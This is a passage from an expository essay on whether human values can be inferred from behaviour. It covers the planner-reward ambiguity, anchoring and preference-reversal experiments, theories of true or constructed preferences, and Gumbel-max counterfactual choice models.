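The first theorem has no conditions, but the results about simplicity hold only for a "reasonable" programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann define this as a language in which the conversions between pairs add at most a small number of bits. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account of the smoker is a single 0 and every other account is an enormous string, which would make the sensible account the simplest. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open problem. The condition is still easy to accept for ordinary languages, where reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list takes a line or two.

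The proofs show that the absurd pairs are close to the minimum length. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible pairs are longer, and they give three reasons for this.

Their first reason is that human irrationality is more complicated than it seems. In anchoring, for example, hearing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify how strong this effect is for her and why it is stronger for chocolate than for wine. But her behaviour contains much of this detail, so any pair compatible with that behaviour has to include it.

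The second reason is more important, because it concerns information that the smoker's behaviour doesn't contain. People disagree about what is rational, and they can change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A sensible account of the smoker therefore reflects its writer's judgements about what is rational, and recording those judgements takes extra bits. The third reason is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple method without finding one, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

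The conjecture could be false. If the smoker's brain does something like applying a planner to a reward, describing that process might be the shortest way to describe her behaviour, and the sensible pair would then be about as short as the absurd ones. It might even be much more probable, since each extra bit of length is usually taken to halve an explanation's probability, so a pair ten bits shorter than its rival would be about a thousand times likelier. But between a pair and its reverse, a difference that small could come from the programming language. For example, the anti-greedy planner may have the shorter program in a language whose basic operation is finding the smallest number, and that is no evidence about the smoker.

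### Changing her surroundings and changing her values

In a structural causal model, the smoker's reward and her situation both cause her choice, and the planner is the equation that combines them. We can ask what she would do if the price doubled, the shop closed or it were evening rather than morning. Every planner-reward pair compatible with her policy π gives the same answers, because π already specifies her choice in each situation. So neither experiments on her surroundings nor individual counterfactuals about them can separate the pairs.

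The pairs predict different behaviour if we change her reward and keep the planner fixed. Each pair in this table fits her actual behaviour, which is to smoke in the morning and throw the pack away in the evening. The other columns show what she would do if an intervention made her value smoking (and keeping the pack) or value not smoking (and throwing it away).

| Explanation of her actual behaviour | If made to value smoking | If made to value not smoking |
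|---|---|---|
| Addicted, values not smoking | Smokes, keeps the pack | Smokes, throws it away |
| Enjoys smoking, mistaken in the evening | Smokes, throws it away | Doesn't smoke, throws it away |
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Smokes, throws it away | Smokes, throws it away |
| Greedy planner, wants whatever she does | Smokes, keeps the pack | Doesn't smoke, throws it away |
| Anti-greedy planner, hates whatever she does | Doesn't smoke, throws it away | Smokes, keeps the pack |
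| Addiction explanation with both signs reversed | Smokes, throws it away | Smokes, keeps the pack |

No two rows are the same, so the two interventions together would identify the right explanation. But it is hard to know which real intervention changes only her reward. Suppose a drug removes her craving and she stops smoking in the mornings. If she was addicted, the drug corrected her planner without changing her values, but if she enjoyed smoking, it took away the pleasure and so changed her reward. To use the drug as a test, the analyst must already know whether the craving is part of what she values.

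Paying her for each morning without a cigarette doesn't avoid the problem. The payment is a change in her surroundings, and π already includes her response to it. To treat the payment as an increase in her reward for not smoking, we have to assume something about her values, namely that she values money.

In an example from Armstrong's essay, the analyst even knows the full mechanism. A simple agent presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button instead. The switch might be like brain surgery that forces the agent to act against its values, or like release from a tiresome social duty, which lets the agent do what it wants. Or it might change which button gives the agent pleasure. These accounts all fit the mechanism, but they imply different values. One reader objected that such a simple device has no values, any more than a retractable pen does, and that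 seems right. But the smoker's drug raises the same question about someone who clearly does have values.

### The parallel argument in economics

Economists have reached a similar conclusion while assuming that people never make mistakes. In *Choices, situations, and happiness*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) consider a person who always picks the option on a menu that makes her happiest. They prove that, whatever choices she makes, any menu could be the one she is happiest facing. This is because she compares only options on the same menu when she chooses. If we add 100 to her happiness with every option on one menu, she makes the same choices but is much happier when she faces that menu.

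One of their examples is a "non-smoking" farm where a person might live happily but feel miserable about having decided to go. Suppose life there is worth 10 to a smoker if someone else sends her and 3 if she signs herself in, while staying at home with her cigarettes is worth 5. She never signs herself in, although she would be happiest if somebody sent her. Another smoker, for whom being sent there would be worth only 1, makes the same choices. Asking either smoker whether she wants to be sent doesn't help, because saying yes would make going her own decision.

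Economists usually exclude such cases by assuming that a person's happiness with an outcome doesn't depend on what else was available. Kőszegi and Rabin think this assumption is often reasonable, but no choice can confirm it, and they give a realistic example where it may fail. In experiments, most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. They may strongly dislike getting less than the stranger but be unwilling to act on envy by taking the stranger's money. In that case they would be happier if someone gave both people $10, even though their choice seems to show that they don't mind getting less. Surveys in which people report less satisfaction when others get more suggest that this is possible.

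Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) are more hopeful than Armstrong and Mindermann. In *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, they argue that a few modest assumptions let an analyst infer preferences and mistakes together. The analyst first finds choices that work as bets and so reveal what the person believes, then compares those beliefs with the true probabilities. If they differ, she looks for a general theory of the mistake that also explains the person's other choices.

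For example, a woman has seen a fair coin land heads six times and can bet on the next flip. A correct bet on heads has a 55% chance of paying $1, and a correct bet on tails has a 45% chance. She bets on tails, which gives her a 22.5% chance of winning instead of the 27.5% she would have had with heads. If she wants the money and doesn't care how the coin lands, she must think that tails has at least a 55% chance of coming up. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is "due" after a run of heads.

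If we know her mistake, we can learn what else she likes. In a similar example, a person who has just seen three heads chooses between two bets on the next flip. The first gives her five oranges for heads or five apples for tails. The second gives her four apples for heads or four oranges for tails. She takes the second, although it offers less fruit. Since she mistakenly thinks tails is more likely, we can infer that she prefers oranges. If we insisted that she was rational, we would have to suppose that she likes betting on tails after a run of heads, and we would not learn which fruit she prefers.

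Few assumptions about values are as safe as the assumption that a dollar is worth the same whichever way a coin lands. Kőszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who plans to give birth without an anaesthetic but asks for one during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case her later choice is better for her. Or the pain may have overcome her self-control, in which case she would have been better off keeping to her plan. Kőszegi and Rabin say researchers can look for other behaviour that distinguishes the two explanations.

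The same question arises about the smoker's mornings and evenings, and there is evidence about drug users. In *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, Kőszegi and Rabin describe a 2002 experiment by Louis Giordano and colleagues, who asked heroin addicts to put a price on a future dose of a heroin substitute. Addicts who were currently satisfied priced it significantly lower than those in withdrawal, although the dose and the future situation were the same. This is good evidence that at least one group misjudged the future. Kőszegi and Rabin conclude that addicts who have no craving underestimate how strong their future cravings will be.

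That conclusion depends on which state of mind we trust. To measure the preferences of someone who misjudges other states, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that there is some state in which she judges them correctly. They suggest that she understands eating on an empty stomach best when she is hungry, but that she may understand impulsive consumption better when the impulse is absent. Under the first rule we would trust the smoker's morning state of mind, and under the second her evening one, so what we conclude about her values depends largely on which rule we choose.

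### Regret and other speech

People judge each other's values and mistakes every day, and their judgements often agree. From this, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what counts as a value or a mistake. Observing behaviour cannot confirm these assumptions, so an analyst has to work out which of them can be defended.

If the smoker says every evening that she shouldn't have smoked, she seems to be telling us which of her choices was the mistake. Armstrong discusses the proposal to rely on such regret in another essay, *Normative assumptions*. It requires the normative assumption that stated regret is accurate. Without that assumption, her words are just more behaviour, which even the indifferent planner can produce.

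The assumption is plausible but sometimes false, because people lie, say what others want to hear and misunderstand themselves. The smoker may express regret only because her family expects it. Training a computer to detect insincere statements would require people to label examples, and Armstrong points out that their labels may be just as unreliable.

Experiments can use people's statements more precisely. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* by Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), people first reported, with an incentive to answer truthfully, which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. They then chose between lotteries and could reconsider any choice that broke a rule they had endorsed. Many revised their choices to fit the rule. Such a revision is better evidence of a mistake than an outsider's opinion, because the person chose the standard herself. But treating her first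 choice as a mistake still assumes that her endorsement of a general rule reflects her values better than that choice did. This assumption calls for caution, because some of Slovic and Tversky's participants changed their view of the rule itself after hearing an argument.

Rules of consistency also require a judgement about which situations are alike. We don't call it inconsistent to prefer cereal in the morning and curry at lunch, because we think the time of day matters to what we want. Armstrong imagines three experiments in which something changes the price a person will pay. In the first she hears a random number, in the second the seller insults or compliments her, and in the third the seller does so in front of an audience. He regards the first as a bias, the third as perfectly rational, and the second as somewhere in between. This assumes that random numbers are irrelevant to what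 people value and that public insults are not. The estimates of how many employees want a pension similarly assumed that the default is irrelevant to what an employee prefers.

Money doesn't provide a neutral test of irrationality either. Economists often show that inconsistent preferences are irrational by describing a series of trades that would each leave the person poorer. But the person might enjoy making the trades and regard the losses as the price of entertainment, as a reader of Armstrong's essay notes. We reject this explanation using knowledge of human psychology that we bring to the data, namely that people don't generally enjoy such trades.

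### Knowledge of how the mind works

Information about how a person is thinking can distinguish between explanations that fit the same choice. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand. Her opponent Bob can beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is playing with great confidence. Alice decides to call, which is consistent with two opposite goals. She may want Bob's money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with him, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

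If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code. One version would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 50%. The other would estimate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it was below 50%. But we could infer her values from the code only if the variable called "chance of winning" represented that chance. Processes in a brain aren't labelled, so a neuroscientist has to decide what each one represents.

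Neuroscience may still exclude some of the absurd pairs. According to *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), many studies explain motivation by supposing that the brain calculates the expected value of outcomes in a common currency. If that is right, people don't work like the indifferent planner, which never uses the reward. The normative assumption is that the quantity the brain calculates is what the person values.

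In a discussion of his earlier essay, Armstrong uses a chess program to show why this isn't obvious. If the program gives up good positions to keep its bishops, its goal may be to keep them, or its goal may be to win and it overestimates their worth. A brain scan of the smoker might show that one process drives her to smoke each morning and another makes her throw the pack away each evening. That would help in treating her, but we would still need to decide which process represents her values.

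### Limits on time and attention

People have limited time, memory and attention, so an apparent mistake may be the best they could reasonably do. A commuter who picks the slower of two similar routes may have lost less on the journey than she saved by not checking the timetable. Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, developed a test for which patterns of apparent mistakes are consistent with someone who weighs the effort of getting information against its benefit. They also showed how much her choices reveal about that effort.

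The normative assumption is that people do as well as they can, by their own values, within their limits. This substantially restricts the planner. It excludes the anti-greedy planner, because someone who always does the worst thing possible isn't making good use of limited attention. The assumption can also be wrong in particular cases. If the smoker never reads about the health risks, she may find the information too hard to get, or she may prefer not to know. An easy summary would help her in the first case but only upset her in the second.

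A craving is harder to explain as a way to save time or attention, since she already knows every evening that she will want to smoke. A researcher might reply that the human mind uses its resources well in the environment where it evolved, and that cigarettes exploit it. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that many biases might look optimal in some ancestral environment. But they object that this approach treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which is clearly false, since many people, for instance, use contraception.

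### Values inferred from other values

Analysts may also be able to infer one value from another. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten the cousin's health. Similarly, someone who wants to avoid flu and believes that a vaccine helps will normally value being vaccinated.

He proposes that the value of an outcome is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other outcomes the person cares about. Suppose catching flu is worth −100 to someone, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 30% to 10%. If vaccination has no intrinsic value for her, it is worth 20. Likewise, if the smoker values being able to run and believes smoking makes this harder, she has a reason to value not smoking even if she never manages to stop.

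The normative assumption is that a person's values are instrumentally rational, meaning she values whatever she believes will help her get what she wants. The assumption is more plausible for values than for actions, because someone can want to stop smoking but keep smoking. It also lets an analyst predict how people would value situations they have never faced, such as a new kind of catastrophe.

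But the proposal doesn't determine the intrinsic values. Smoking might have an instrumental value of -20 for her because it harms her health, and an intrinsic value of 30 because she enjoys it for its own sake. The formula also allows us to reverse the sign of every intrinsic value, since every total then changes sign too and all the instrumental relations still hold. A person who wanted to catch flu would value avoiding the vaccine at 20. To exclude the reversed explanation, the analyst needs to know the sign of at least one value already, for example that people generally dislike being ill.

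De Font-Reaulx leaves one case open. Suppose a person values smoking only because he wrongly believes that it hardly affects his health. An analyst who infers his values correctly will find that he wants cigarettes but wouldn't want them if he knew the facts. To decide which finding an assistant should act on, she would need a further normative assumption about whether his informed values count for more than his current ones.

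## The constructed-preference view: there may be no fixed preference to find

On the constructed-preference view, a person may have no preference between two options until somebody asks her to choose. She then forms one from whatever is in front of her, including details irrelevant to how good the options are. If so, the question "what would she have preferred?" may have several answers, or none. This view goes further than that of most sceptics, who doubt that choices can show which values a person has but accept that she has some.

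Few researchers believe that people construct every preference, and the dispute is about the extent to which they do. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, describe two extremes. Economists traditionally assume that preferences exist before the choice, while some psychologists hold that people build them from the task and its context. They say most researchers hold an intermediate view, that people construct preferences when they are new to something.

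### Prices built on an arbitrary number

The best-known evidence comes from six experiments in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003). In one, 55 business students looked at six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, students first said whether they would buy it at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase, so they had a reason to answer honestly.

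Students with numbers above the median offered 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. But more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball. They seemed to know which they liked better, but not what either was worth to them.

Students may know little about keyboards, so the other experiments used unpleasant experiences that people could sample first, mainly a high-pitched scream played over headphones.

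| What people valued | Numbers they saw first | After a low number | After a high number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyboard, most they would pay | Social security digits, lowest and highest fifths | $16 | $56 |
| Scream of 10 to 60 seconds, least they would accept | 10¢ or 50¢ | 40¢ | 60¢ |
| Scream of 100 to 600 seconds, least they would accept | Social security digits, below and above the median | $3.55 | $5.76 |
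| Scream of 60 seconds, bid in an auction | 10¢ or $1 | 67¢ | $2.11 |
| Longest scream they preferred to drinking vinegar and Gatorade | 1 or 3 minutes | 82 seconds | 162 seconds |

In every group, people asked for more money to hear a longer scream. The gap between the low and high groups did not close over nine rounds, even though participants kept hearing the sound. In the auctions, the bids of people competing against each other converged, but the level they converged to depended on the starting number.

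Ariely and colleagues suggest that people start with a range of acceptable prices, and that their first answer becomes a precedent for later ones. Suppose a shopper would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she happens to agree to $25 for the ordinary bottle, she will value the rare one at more than $25 from then on. Someone who remembered all her choices and wanted them to be transitive would never break a revealed-preference axiom. This is a difficulty for the bounds view, because people can pass its consistency tests without having had the preferences their choices seem to reveal.

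People may have no settled sense of even whether an experience is good or bad. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which this was true of some people who had already sampled the experience.

Attempts to replicate the anchoring results have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012), in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. Li and colleagues (2025) repeated a field experiment on what residents would pay to manage water runoff. According to the replication atlas that holds FORRT's entry on *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing*, they found an effect of 3.4%, with a confidence interval from −3.4% to 10%, and rejected the size of the original estimate. But Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in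 *The Robustness of Anchoring Effects on Preferential Judgments*, combined earlier data with new replications and concluded that anchoring generally affects what people will pay.

The largest review, Schley and Weingarten's *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, covers 2,601 results on judgements of all kinds. It puts the average gap between high- and low-anchor groups at about 0.8 of a standard deviation, a large effect. The preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, adds that the effect shrinks or vanishes when the anchor is random or when people have a financial incentive. However, incentives made no difference in the reviewers' own experiment with 1,968 people.

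If people respond mainly to numbers that seem informative, anchoring may only show that they are easily misled about prices. The behavioural view could then model anchoring as a mistake, and people could have had preferences all along. Ariely and colleagues have some evidence against this reading. In one experiment, people priced three different sounds after seeing 10¢, 50¢ and 90¢, in rising or falling order. By the third sound, both groups had seen the same numbers and so had the same information. Yet those who started at 90¢ asked for 63¢, while those who started at 10¢ asked for 45¢.

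### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In a preference reversal, people rank the same options in opposite orders depending on how they are asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported the classic case in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971). In a typical pair of bets, one is a likely win, with a 35 in 36 chance of paying $4 and a loss of $1 otherwise. The other is a long shot, with an 11 in 36 chance of paying $16 and a loss of $1.50 otherwise. Both are worth about $3.85 on average. Many people choose the likely win but put a higher price on the long shot. In the first experiment, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the likely win. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

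In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), the economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit the finding. They suspected that people had answered carelessly because nothing was at stake, so they ran the experiment with real payoffs. People who chose the likely win priced the long shot higher in 70% of cases, compared with 56% in a group that played without real payoffs. People who chose the long shot reversed only 13% of the time. Random slips alone can't easily explain why reversals were so much more common in one direction.

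Reversals do become rarer in some markets. Cox and Grether (1996) found that after five rounds of an auction, people's bids mostly agreed with their choices. The auction may have helped people discover a preference they already had, or given them one. We can't tell which from the agreement alone, because bids in the auctions for unpleasant sounds were also stable, but around arbitrary levels.

### What has to stay the same

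When we raised Dana's fare to 4 in Pearl's action step, we kept the same formula for the utility of the bus, 0.9 − 0.15 × fare. The 0.9 and the 0.15 describe Dana, and the step is sound only if changing her fare doesn't change them. The forecast of Danish car purchases under a lower tax needs the same assumption. Economists have worried about it at least since 1976, when Robert Lucas warned that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another. A common remedy is to base forecasts on people's tastes and assume that policy doesn't change them. On the constructed-preference view, a policy can change tastes too.

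Suppose the first fare Dana sees works as an anchor. She rides either way, but she comes to value the trip at 3 if that fare is 2 and at 5 if it is 4. Next month everyone pays 4, and Dana rides only if her first fare was 4. An analyst can add the first fare to the model as another cause of her choice and predict both outcomes correctly. But the model now contains two values for the trip and gives no basis for choosing one as Dana's own.

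### When the intervention changes the person

Habits cause a similar problem without any manipulation by an experimenter. Suppose a commuter's utility for the bus is 1 lower than for the car on the logit scale, so she takes the bus on 27% of days. The bus company then gives her a free month, and she gets used to riding. Her utility for the bus is now 0.5 higher than for the car, and she takes the bus on 62% of days at the old fare. If we keep the utility of the car at zero, losing the bus would have lowered her expected utility by 0.31 before the free month and would lower it by 0.97 after.

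George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) that economists can explain such changes by accumulated experience while holding tastes fixed. Someone who listens to more music, for example, gets better at enjoying it. For the commuter, this means one utility function with past rides as an extra variable, which often predicts her choices well. But her choices show only the difference in value between bus and car. The free month may have raised the bus's value to her by 1.5 or lowered the car's by 1.5. She would behave the same way in either case, even though the month would have benefited her in the first and harmed her in the second.

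Advertising raises the same doubt. If a campaign gets more people to take the bus, they may have learned about a faster route, with no change in what they care about. Or the campaign may have changed what they care about by making them ashamed to be seen driving.

Recommender systems, which use people's past behaviour to choose what to show them, can change people's tastes and then learn from the changed tastes. Suppose a listener rates jazz at 6 and pop at 4. A year of mostly jazz would leave her ratings unchanged, but after a year of mostly pop, she would rate pop at 8 and jazz at 3.

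| What the app plays for a year | Worth by her present tastes | Worth by the tastes she would then have |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly jazz | 6 | 6 |
| Mostly pop | 4 | 8 |

The app should play jazz to suit her present tastes but pop to suit her later ones. We can't settle which it should play by asking her in a year, because she will then prefer whichever kind of music the app has played.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider whose values an AI system should serve in such cases. If it serves a person's current preferences, it may shift or manipulate them in undesirable ways. If it combines the preferences of her past, present and future selves, someone has to decide how much each self counts, and the calculation ignores what makes her one person. It could allow only legitimate changes in her preferences, but there is no obvious test for which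 changes are legitimate. The preferences a person ends up with don't always deserve more weight, because people adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings and may stop wanting what they can't have.

### The ideal chooser

In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), the economist John Harsanyi proposed a standard that doesn't depend on when we ask. He distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice.

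This is an individual counterfactual. To find the true preference of the man who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it hardly affects his health, we correct that belief, keep everything else about him the same, and work out what he would want, which is not to smoke.

More information sometimes seems to improve a judgement. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two political candidates, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to the district and another who would bring 5,000 but had a drink-driving conviction. People who judged the candidates separately favoured the first, while those who saw them side by side favoured the second. It is hard to know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot without a comparison, so there is a good case for trusting the side-by-side judgement.

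The counterfactual is harder to define when the ideal chooser is very different from the actual one. Someone deciding whether to have children could learn many of the relevant facts only by raising children, and that would probably change what she cares about. If learning the facts in a different order would leave her with different values, she has more than one ideal self. The method needs some core of values that stays fixed as she learns more, and proponents of the constructed-preference view doubt that such a core exists.

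Full information may not be enough to determine a preference, even in simple cases. The students who priced the scream had already heard it and knew how long it would last. More careful reasoning would hardly have helped them decide whether to ask for 40¢ or 60¢.

### The objection to an inner rational agent

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden take this doubt further in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that economists who correct choices for mistakes treat each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and then try to work out what that agent wants. Infante and colleagues object that there is no evidence from psychology for such an agent.

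One of their examples is a cafeteria customer who takes cake or fruit, whichever comes first in the display. They imagine giving him perfect knowledge, attention, memory and self-control. He would no longer make errors of reasoning, but he might still feel more like cake when he sees it first. No principle of logic requires him to want the same thing in both cases. So even if we remove all his mistakes, we may not find a consistent preference between cake and fruit.

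The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied in *On the Econ Within* (2016) that economists can correct for mistakes without assuming an inner rational agent. On his account, they need to claim only that the person would prefer something else if a particular error were absent. That seems right for a commuter who wants to get to work but boards the wrong bus after misreading the timetable. It helps less with the cake, because the customer knows what both dishes are and we can't point to an error.

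Sugden's own answer is to stop looking for true preferences and ask whether people have the opportunity to get whatever they may turn out to want. This works for a cafeteria that can offer both dishes, but it is less useful for deciding which dish to put first or for choosing on another person's behalf.

### Counting only choices that never reverse

In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel keep a weaker link between choice and welfare. They describe each choice by its menu and its frame. A frame is anything about the situation that may affect the choice but should not affect how we judge the options, such as the order of dishes in a display. One option counts as better than a second only if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame.

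A student might pay up to $16 for a keyboard after seeing a low number and up to $56 after seeing a high one. Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, buying it for $10 is better for her than going without, because she would buy it at that price after seeing either number. Buying it for $60 is worse, because she would refuse in both cases. At any price between $16 and $56, the rule gives no verdict, so we don't have to decide which number misled her.

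The rule also handles preference reversals. Suppose someone chooses the likely win over the long shot, the long shot over $5 in cash, and $5 over the likely win. If each choice showed that one option was better, her welfare ranking would be circular. Suppose she then chooses from all three at once. Whichever option she takes, she passes over one that she previously chose over it, so the rule no longer ranks those two. In general, the rule never produces a circular ranking if the evidence includes a choice from all the options together.

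A drawback of this caution is that one odd frame can remove a ranking. If a shopper once buys the wrong wine because the label is in a foreign language, we can no longer say that she is better off with the one she usually prefers. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the analyst exclude choices when there is other evidence that the person misunderstood the options. But deciding what counts as misunderstanding requires a normative assumption, and an analyst who excludes enough frames ends up describing an ideal chooser again.

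The rule also requires knowing what the same person would choose in every frame, and we usually see her in only one. By comparing separate groups, each seen in a different frame, an analyst can at best put bounds on how many people would choose the same way in all of them, as with the employees whose pension choices followed the default. A choice that never changes between frames can still rest on a mistake, like the employee's false belief about the bicycle.

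### Inferring reasons and values instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people construct their preferences, but say they construct them from reasons and values. If we know only that Dana prefers the bus to her car, we can't tell whether she would like a new tram, but we could make a good guess if we knew that she enjoys reading on the way to work. So they argue that an analyst should try to infer these reasons and values.

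The proposed model has three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each value that matters to her, such as quiet or punctuality. She then commensurates the values, which means weighing them against each other in the situation at hand. Finally, she decides. Suppose a commuter scores the bus 8 for quiet and 4 for punctuality, and the car 3 for quiet and 9 for punctuality. On workdays she gives quiet a weight of 0.3 and punctuality 0.7, so she prefers the car by 7.2 to 5.2. On Sundays she swaps the weights and prefers the bus by 6.8 to 4.8. Her preference reverses even though her scores for the bus and the car stay the same.

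Some of the anchoring results fit this picture. The social security digits changed how much money students wanted for hearing the scream, but had no detectable effect on how annoying they ranked it compared with missing a bus or having a blood test. Students may have had a stable view of how annoying the scream was, but an arbitrary way of converting that annoyance into money. The trade-off between the scream and the vinegar drink also moved, and it too required people to weigh one thing against another. These results are only suggestive, because a study of 90 students could easily miss a small effect on the rankings.

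Something must still stay the same under intervention. The commuter's scores must not change on Sunday, and her weights must depend on the situation in a way the analyst can learn. The model also has more unknowns than a single utility function, so choices alone identify it less well. For example, a commuter who cared about exercise and cost could make the same trips. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that decisions may reveal too little about people's values. They suggest drawing on language models, which learn from text how people use words such as "helpful", but warn that language models alone would be poor models of people.

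They still rely partly on the idea of an ideal chooser. When discussing how to interpret mistakes, they link a person's preferences to how she would act if she were more thoughtful and better informed, and they give more weight to decisions she took longer over.

In their model, weighing the options may not produce a ranking. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may understand both options fully and still be unable to rank them. A utility function would have to assign one a higher value or give both the same value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have the analyst record that she has no ranking, and an AI assistant give her the facts without pretending to know which country is better for her.

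## What the noise stands for

Two analysts can agree on every choice probability and still disagree about what one person would have done. In the bus company's trial, both models predict that 60% of the town rides at a fare of 2 and 30% at a fare of 4. Of those who rode at 2, 30% would also have ridden at 4 if the noise is drawn anew at each fare, but 50% would have if each commuter's noise is a fixed trait and monotonicity holds.

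*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes this kind of difference by giving each situation its own noise variable. Dana would have one for a fare of 2 and another for a fare of 4. Forecasting ridership requires only each variable's own distribution, but inferring what Dana would have done at 4, given that she rode at 2, also requires knowing how the two variables are related.

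How Dana's choices at different fares are related depends on what the noise is. Her sore knee would have hurt just as much at a fare of 4. But if she was undecided and tossed a coin, the coin might have landed differently at that fare. Beckers accepts an unobserved variable only if it stands for a property of the world that we understand and know to exist. A sore knee meets this condition, but a variable invented to list what Dana would do at each fare does not.

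### Car, bus or bicycle

With two options, every model with fixed noise that satisfies monotonicity gives the same 50%, but with three, even models with fixed noise can disagree. Suppose 50% of a town drives, 30% takes the bus and 20% cycles. The town then raises parking charges and opens a bus lane, after which 20% drive, 50% take the bus and 30% cycle. The models can give different answers about what someone who took the bus before the change would have done under the new conditions.

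One model gives each commuter a single number, U, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and divides that range into intervals in the order car, bus, bicycle. Before the change, she drives if U is below 0.5, takes the bus if it is between 0.5 and 0.8, and cycles if it is higher. After the change, the cut-offs are 0.2 and 0.7. Bus riders with U between 0.5 and 0.7 therefore stay on the bus, and those with U between 0.7 and 0.8, one third of them, switch to the bicycle.

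Another model gives each option its own Gumbel noise term and keeps all three terms fixed. The commuter takes the option with the highest sum of noise and ln(share), where "share" is the fraction of the town choosing that option. The change adds ln(0.5/0.3), or 0.51, to the sum for the bus and ln(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, to the sum for the bicycle. It adds ln(0.2/0.5), or −0.92, to the sum for the car. For a bus rider, the bus already had the highest sum, and it gains the most, so she never switches.

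| How the noise works | Stays on the bus | Switches to the car | Switches to the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel terms, held fixed | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One number, with the bus in the middle | 67% | 0% | 33% |
| One number, with the bus first or last | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| New draws after the change | 50% | 20% | 30% |

*Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms* (Lorberbom, Maddison and colleagues, 2021) gives a formula that confirms the result for Gumbel noise. To find the probability that someone takes the bus both before and after the change, we divide each other option's share by the bus's share in each situation and keep the larger ratio for each option. The ratios are 5/3 for the car and 2/3 for the bicycle. The probability is 1/(1 + 5/3 + 2/3), or 0.3, which equals the bus's original share, so everyone who took the bus before the change still takes it afterward.

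In the interval model, the answer depends on the order of the options. If that order is arbitrary, the prediction that a third of bus riders switch is arbitrary too. But sometimes the order is meaningful. For example, if U measures how much a commuter likes exercise, it may be natural to put the bus between the car and the bicycle, because taking the bus involves walking to the stop.

### Why Gumbel-max choosers stay put

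The model with fixed Gumbel terms is Oberst and Sontag's Gumbel-max model, which uses the same choice rule as McFadden's logit model. In logit, the logarithm of an option's probability equals its utility minus a constant shared by all options, so adding the noise to the log probabilities ranks the options the same way as adding it to the utilities. Oberst and Sontag apply the rule to any set of discrete outcomes, however the analyst estimated their probabilities, and assume the noise stays fixed between the actual and imagined situations. McFadden's model doesn't need the noise to stay fixed to forecast shares.

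They chose the model because it satisfies a condition they call counterfactual stability. If a person chose option i, and a change multiplies the probability of i by at least as much as that of another option, j, stability means that she would not have switched to j. In the example, the change multiplies the bus's share by 1.67, the bicycle's by 1.5 and the car's by 0.4, so in every stable model all the bus riders would still have taken the bus. With only two options, stability implies monotonicity, so the Gumbel-max model also gives 50% for the fare trial.

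Stability can allow answers that other knowledge would exclude, even though it seems reasonable. In an example from Haugh and Singal, untreated patients have a 20% chance of a bad outcome, 30% of a better one and 50% of the best. With treatment, the chances are 20%, 20% and 60%. Suppose doctors know that the treatment never makes anyone worse. Then a patient who had the better outcome without treatment could not have had the bad one with it. Stability still allows that bad outcome, because treatment lowers the chance of the better outcome and leaves the chance of the bad one unchanged.

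### Other models are stable too

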